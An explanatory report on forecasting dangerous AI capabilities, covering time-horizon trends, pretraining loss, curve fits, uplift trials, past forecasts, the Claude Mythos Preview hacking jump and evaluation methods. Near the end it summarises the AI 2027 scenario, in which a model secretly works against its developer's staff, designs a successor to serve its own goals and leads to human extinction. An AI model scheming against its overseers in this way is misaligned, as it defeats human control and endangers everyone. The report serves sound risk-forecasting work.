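The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

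Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Beyond 30 minutes, the relation is close to the one METR assumed, so the problem distorts the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

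A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A fixed delay of about 20 months, or about five doublings, would produce a 33-fold gap, but it wouldn't explain Naam's finding that the gap was widening.

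How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, so an attacker's AI can check its own progress, much as it can on METR's original tasks. A long campaign of deception inside a company is more like ordinary office work, with vague goals and late feedback. Results on METR's newer tasks suggest that models are weaker at such work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful.

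### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text or code that it didn't see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. The tester then averages the loss over every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so an average loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

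OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this number captures most of what matters. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because more probable words take fewer bits to store. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data.

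Forecasters like loss because it follows scaling laws. If a developer keeps the same recipe and increases the computing power C, the loss L falls roughly as

L = E + A/C^α

E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the rest. A common explanation for these diminishing returns is that text contains a few very frequent patterns and many rare ones. A larger model trained on more data learns more of the rare patterns, but each new one helps predict fewer words than the last. Developers can't derive the constants from theory, so they measure them on small models and extend the curve to the large model they plan to train.

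Forecasts of a model's loss are probably the most dependable in the field, but they cover only part of its ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws in 2020, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Adding the release date improves the forecast. Ivanov found that, among 19 open-weight reasoning models, the base model's loss and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

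The law also assumes that model design and data quality stay fixed, but developers keep improving both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was tiny by industry standards, so the figures may not hold for large models. But a forecaster predicting the loss of a model two years from now still has to guess how much the data will improve by then, because scaling laws don't predict that.

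### Eight curves through the same points

Extending a trend requires choosing a curve. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested how much that choice matters by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In the table, y is the score and t is time in years. The other letters are constants, unrelated to those in the formulas above.

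| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each group, but reasoning models can have a higher line and a steeper one |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | Constant before and after the bend |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
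| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The study used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means each doubling takes less time than the one before.

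Epoch tested how well the curves predicted later scores from earlier ones. It fitted all eight curves to the early part of each series (for the ECI, scores up to June 2024) and compared their predictions with the later scores. It then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead, because a shorter horizon would hardly count as forecasting and a longer one would leave too few later scores to check against.

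Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep. The result held whether Epoch counted only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases, or the best score on each day. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, a setting companies haven't trained them for. Epoch also had just a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

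The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They are weaker evidence about abilities that a computer can't check. They also aren't fully independent, since the same training would raise all three.

Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. For each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one, and removing a few observations could change which curve did best. Even the size and date of the 2024 speed-up vary with the method. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024.

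Curves that nearly agree over six months can be very far apart later. Suppose the best ECI score is rising by 14 points a year today. A straight line predicts a gain of 7 points in six months and 28 in two years. A hyperbolic curve that has the same slope today and reaches infinity in three years predicts gains of 8.4 and 84 points. The 1.4-point difference at six months is well within the uncertainty of a single ECI score, so a test then couldn't reliably distinguish the two curves. Yet if a danger threshold were 30 points above today's best score, the straight line would reach it in just over two years and the hyperbolic curve in about 15 months.

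METR also forecast only six months ahead when a safety judgment depended on the forecast. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the trend in time horizons aggressively over that period and concluded that further development would pose a low risk if trends held. It added that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power.

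### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

A break of this kind seems to have appeared in OpenAI's pretraining a few months later. In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

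A forecaster who extended the old line for two years from February 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.044. On the new line, loss falls by 0.312 over the same period, which would have taken 14 years at the old pace. Perplexity falls by 4% on the old line and 27% on the new one. Extending the new line could overestimate progress, because it is based on only the few models released over nine months.

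METR's researchers warn against reading too much into the figure of seven. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, puts the steepening at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. That gives a two-year fall of about 0.18 to 0.44. The researchers also found no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 as well, but less clearly, partly because it had kept improving in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

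If pretraining really improved so much faster, there must be a reason the other measures show no break. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. According to Techkoll, a model can improve on benchmarks by getting better at this while its loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on this and on better pretraining in different proportions over time. The researchers presented the idea as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than METR's full reports.

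Part of the break could also come from the measurement. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) collects several doubts. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for that, although a change in 2024 couldn't by itself produce a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent models may look better on code because companies now train them on more of it. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models and found that measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference to the relation between loss and ability. This weakens Ord's objection, but OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

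gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. The comment points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had, so the steep fall would end once the company had caught up. If OpenAI has instead found a faster way to improve its models, the steep fall could go on for years. A forecaster can't yet tell which explanation is right, and they lead to very different forecasts for models in 2028.

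### From a general score to a particular danger

Even a perfect forecast of the ECI or of loss wouldn't show what the model could do in a laboratory or on a computer network. In the item-response formula, a dangerous task has its own difficulty b and discrimination a. As long as every model fails at the task, the results show only that b is high, not whether the first model to succeed will be the next one or one released five years from now.

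Discrimination, a, determines how much warning there is once models begin to succeed. The chance of success goes from 10% to 90% as ability rises by 4.4/a. If a is 1 per ECI point, the rise is 4.4 points, which takes less than four months at 14 points a year. If a is 0.1, the rise is 44 points, which takes about three years. Differences of this size are normal. Epoch AI designed its mathematics index assuming that 95% of questions would have a discrimination between one-tenth of the median and ten times the median.

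Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether dangerous abilities could appear abruptly. That year, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, accuracy on arithmetic with several-digit numbers stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

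Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The skill at each step improves gradually, but the score for the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the abruptness disappeared.

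This explains the graphs well, but it is less reassuring about danger. Someone trying to make a pathogen may get nothing from nine correct steps out of ten, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Partial credit helps a forecaster who already knows which steps matter and has tested them separately while models still can't do the whole task. That is more realistic for a cyberattack than for loss of control. The ten-step calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. A person or model that noticed failed steps and repeated them would succeed earlier than the calculation implies.

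Don't Worry About the Vase reports that when OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, but no similar law predicts the abilities that come with it, such as the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to build the missing link from experiments. They define harmful capability uplift, U, as people's performance on a harmful task with AI divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. If U is 2, AI has doubled what they can do. Measuring it takes a trial with human participants, which can last months, and developers may have released newer models by the end. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore use the models that researchers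 have already tested to fit an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on public benchmarks, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on the corresponding benchmark. Researchers would put a new model version's benchmark scores into the equation and estimate its uplift within a day or so. They would run another human trial only as a spot check, or if the estimate passed a set limit. Each danger would have its own benchmarks, such as graduate biology exams for biological weapons, or programming and hacking tests for cyberattacks.

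Nobody has fitted the equation yet, and there is very little data to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations on harmful tasks, and four of them give no figure for uplift. On reconstructing a virus, they found figures for three models: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The order is what one would expect, but three points are too few to fit an equation with several benchmarks in it. The measurements are also noisy. For drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons, Anthropic's report on Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 2.1, and a later Anthropic report gave 1.5 for the same model. That difference of 0.6 is larger than the difference of 0.2 between Sonnet 3.7 and its successor, Sonnet 4, which scored 1.7 in the later report.

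The trials can't use real attacks, so participants do harmless tasks that resemble them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task if performance on it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained. They intend the equation for minor new versions of a model, where it would be most reliable but abilities would change least. It would fail in the case that worries people most, when a beginner who could do nothing alone succeeds with AI, because the denominator would be zero and U would be infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning sign in itself, but an equation fitted to ratios of 1.3 and 1.8 can't predict one.

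### When AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolation also assumes that research will continue at its usual speed, but AI now does some of the research. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the best ECI score rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, getting from 170 to 200 would take 13 months instead of 26. If faster progress then produced AI that was better at research, the pace would rise again and the trend would keep curving upwards, as in the steeper curves that Epoch tested.

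The evidence from Anthropic has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's discussion thread that is still in use, separates the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic may have got the large gains from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Those gains would make the company's progress faster but steady, with no reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

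The argument is plausible, although it rests on few scores. It also means that the industry's trend can mislead anyone forecasting a particular model. The industry's best score rose fairly evenly after 2024 because OpenAI led at first and Anthropic caught up later. A forecast that applied this trend to Anthropic's next model would have been too high before Anthropic's pace changed and too low afterwards.

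For now, models' poor judgment may limit how much AI can speed up research. Reinforcement learning works less well for skills such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and takes a long time to show. But according to Lorica, Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with help from AI.

If the pace did double, outsiders would not notice at once, because an extra 14 points a year would take about three months to exceed an error of three or four points in a single score. Internal deployment before release would add to the delay.

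## How have past forecasts of dangerous AI abilities turned out?

Epoch AI tested its eight curves against scores it already had. Forecasts recorded before the results are known are a stricter test, and there are now enough of them to compare forecasts made years in advance with warnings about a developer's next model.

### Years ahead

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used historical examples to argue against trusting long-range forecasts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people who can't see how to do something feel much the same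 whether it is fifty years away or two. He also argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts aren't among them.

One objection is that Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong and the technology eventually worked. Experts who expected a technology too soon are just as easy to find. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Fermi's forecast wasn't clearly bad either, since someone who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when an invention really was decades away, so the words are not a sign that it is close.

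His evidence from AI research is harder to dismiss as selective. In a survey of 352 researchers, one group gave a 50% chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Another group was asked about every task instead of every occupation, and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the researchers can't have had a stable estimate in mind.

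Forecasting contests avoid hand-picked cases because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started one in August 2021. Forecasters competing for prize money predicted the best score any AI would have on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly optimistic to Steinhardt.

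They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They expected a top score of 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%. Their forecasts had treated both results as very unlikely. But progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate manipulation.

The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked much better, because a single new model accounted for most of their error. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and it gave about a 75% chance that the score would be lower than the one AI reached in 2022.

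Experts in biology and biosecurity made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 of them and 22 top generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

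The experts also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Their answers imply that they should have raised their estimate fivefold within months.

In another study, forecasters erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well novices would do with AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions collected from 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would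 complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

That is about four people against five, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and later models may help more. But the forecasts were clearly too high. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%.

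So a forecaster who had correctly predicted o3's score on the virology test could still have been wrong to conclude that o3 would help a beginner make a virus. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### One year ahead

Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead have improved since 2022. In July of that year, Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile, so both were well within the range he expected. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but the forecasters from the original contest again missed badly on MMLU.

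A larger test came from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. The table shows most of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
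| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of cyber risk from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating of risk from models acting on their own from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |

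The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were almost exact. The largest error on a benchmark was on hacking. The risk rating that forecasters thought least likely to rise, at 30%, was the one for weapons of mass destruction, and it did rise. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so ignorance of the dangers doesn't explain these results. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, and many doubted that AI could give non-experts much help with weapons. The rise in the weapons rating doesn't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

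Predictions for 2026 also turned out too cautious, though not in every field. In January the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten, two each for games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each field it gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. By mid-August several AI systems had perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, so the blog's author judged that it had in effect surpassed the 20% task of writing a paper good enough for a top journal. In logistics, however, AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

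Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that, overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, so something expected to take a year would take eight or nine months. An error of three or four months is respectable for a forecast of the date, but with six frontier releases a year, the forecast would point to a model one or two releases too late.

### The developer's next model

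Developers can do better, because they test unfinished versions that nobody else has seen. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter protections, called ASL-3, because that model might help people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, with those protections three months later. It was the first model that either Anthropic or OpenAI treated as possibly over the threshold for such protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that it had.

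OpenAI's first warning also came in February 2025, in its safety report on deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The company said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its "High" threshold soon. It repeated the warning in April, when it released o3, and again in June. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and as a precaution it treated the agent as High.

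OpenAI had therefore warned five months ahead that a model would reach the threshold, but it hadn't said which one. Between the first warning and ChatGPT agent, it released several models that it did not treat as High, including o3, which had matched the virologists.

OpenAI's warning about hacking was even less specific. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. About eight weeks later, in February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having reached that threshold. Because the warning covered every new model, it couldn't be wrong about which one would reach the threshold. Such a warning can still be useful because it lets a company prepare safeguards before it needs them.

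These successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Unlike an outside forecaster, the company can influence whether its forecast comes true, because it sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether to apply the label. If it has already said its next model may need stricter protections, and has spent months preparing them, it has little reason to hold them back when the test results are unclear.

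### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, because of how well it could find and exploit flaws in software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. But a forecaster who extended the trend from those models would have expected much weaker hacking abilities than Mythos has.

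Anthropic measures its models on its own version of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. Up to Opus 4.6, its best score had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, a pace that would have added a little over two points in the two months before Mythos. Mythos scored about 5.8 points above that trend, according to Anthropic figures that a commenter quotes under *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the jump. That gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

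Anthropic also fitted two joined lines to its scores, trying the bend at each of the three models before Mythos. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The range is wide because the later line is based on very few models. If the bend is at the model just before Mythos, the later line's slope depends almost entirely on Mythos's score, which was uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for such a capable model.

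Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details private. Its next release, Opus 4.7, came later in April and was only about one point above the old trend line, within the normal error, so someone who had steepened the trend after Mythos would have expected too much of it. A possible reason, according to *Claude Mythos #3* by the blogger thezvi, is that Mythos fits the old trend if one allows for the time that had passed and its larger size, although the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a kind of break.

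Estimates of the jump also varied with the measure:

| Measure | Compared with | Months ahead of trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal index | Anthropic's earlier models | About 5 | Calculated from Anthropic's figures |
| Estimated ECI score | Models from all developers | About 1 (range −1 to 3.7) | *How good is Mythos?* |
| Hacking tests with results by May | Models from all developers | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | *How good is Mythos?* |
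| Hacking tests with results by June | Models from all developers | About 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | Epoch AI |

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, concluded that Mythos's hacking ability was close to the trend and roughly level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 only about three. The estimates differed partly because testers had used two versions of Mythos. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave to outside organizations in April was much stronger. Many of the older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models, and harder ones had since appeared.

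The tests in Epoch's comparison mostly measure exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. The British government's AI Security Institute tested a broader ability, carrying out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt, so a forecaster who gave partial credit for steps would have expected this result.

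Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos was much better than older models at finding software flaws. Across 21 organizations, including companies that used Mythos to check their software, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

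Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its developers had already searched with other AI tools. Its clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

In April, Mythos reached a level of exploit development that the trend had put at about November 2026. By November, Anthropic had released at least four newer models, so a forecaster relying on the trend would have named the wrong model. The company knew before anyone else. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report, says staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard about it.

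### AI 2027 and its numbered models

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, comes closest of these forecasts to naming a dangerous generation of models. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of numbered models. Agent-1 speeds up the company's research, and China steals Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-3 programs better than the best humans. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the company's staff find evidence that it is working against them.

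The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models. Even in an invented story, there is no simple answer to which model is to blame. Agent-4 is the first model that is both hostile and capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but Agent-5 gains far more power. Neither would have killed anyone if the company had stopped using Agent-4 after finding the evidence against it.

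AI 2027 presents its scenario as one concrete possibility. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that the effects of AI on its own development begin to compound. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach human level across the board, but their median dates were later. This is consistent, because a forecast can peak in one year and still put more than half of its probability on the many years after it. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031 when he discussed it in a post that Epoch AI quotes.

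In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now put the date at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A change from 2028 to 2030 is small for a long-range forecast, but at six frontier releases a year, it means twelve more models would be released before the expected date.

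## Can testing each model replace predicting it?

A developer that can't predict which model will be dangerous can test each one once it exists. The tester only has to find out what one finished model can do, not guess which company will reach an ability first or how big the next advance will be. For years the results were easy to interpret because models failed the tests by wide margins. They are harder to interpret now that the best models pass many of the tests.

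### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and which steps would be hardest. They can't test the harm itself, so they choose a safe proxy task that needs similar skills. They then get the model to perform as well as they can, score the results, and judge whether its ability is above or below a level of concern.

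Some models need much less testing than others. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include major developers, describes one method that takes little work and two that take more in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The first is to compare the new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does worse on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can usually stop there. If it doesn't, evaluators can identify something that an attack requires and most attackers lack, such as laboratory skill, and test whether the model provides it. They can also simulate a large part of an attack and compare how often people succeed with and without the model.

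Anthropic used a human trial of this kind when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It was testing whether the model could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. As a proxy, experts with PhDs used the model to write step-by-step plans for reconstructing a difficult virus, which nobody carried out. Anthropic gave them a version without the usual refusals, so that safeguards wouldn't hide the model's ability. Graders counted the critical failures in each plan, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided that if the average was below 1.8, it could no longer rule out that the model could give a weapons programme substantial help. The experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so Anthropic judged that the model couldn't give that much help.

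Anthropic lowered the limit from 4.5 failures in earlier rounds to 1.8 after consulting experts, because even a few errors can ruin a plan in a real laboratory. The lower limit also makes the alarm harder to set off. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both limits, but the experts who had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures, only about one more than the old limit.

METR's test of autonomy follows the same steps. The worry is that a model able to carry out long technical projects alone might speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. The proxy is a collection of software tasks that a computer can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then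 run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check for cheating. The score is the time horizon. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and someone still has to judge whether the horizon is long enough to be dangerous.

Most of Anthropic's tests are what it calls rule-out evaluations. They are meant to be easier than the dangerous activity, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous. A model that passes might be dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test to find out.

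### Why "the model cannot do it" was the easiest argument

Ability is only one of the conditions for a catastrophe, but a developer that can show its model lacks the ability to cause one doesn't have to prove anything about its customers' intentions, the model's own tendencies, or the strength of its filters. This is called an inability argument, and for a weak model a few cheap benchmarks are enough to support it.

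In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published around the start of 2025, the METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. Those scores were already rising quickly. AI reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023, within a year. On a test of correcting laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% two months after the test came out, while experts with internet access scored about 79%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies ways to contain untrustworthy AI, predicted that over the next year it would stop being possible to argue that models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities.

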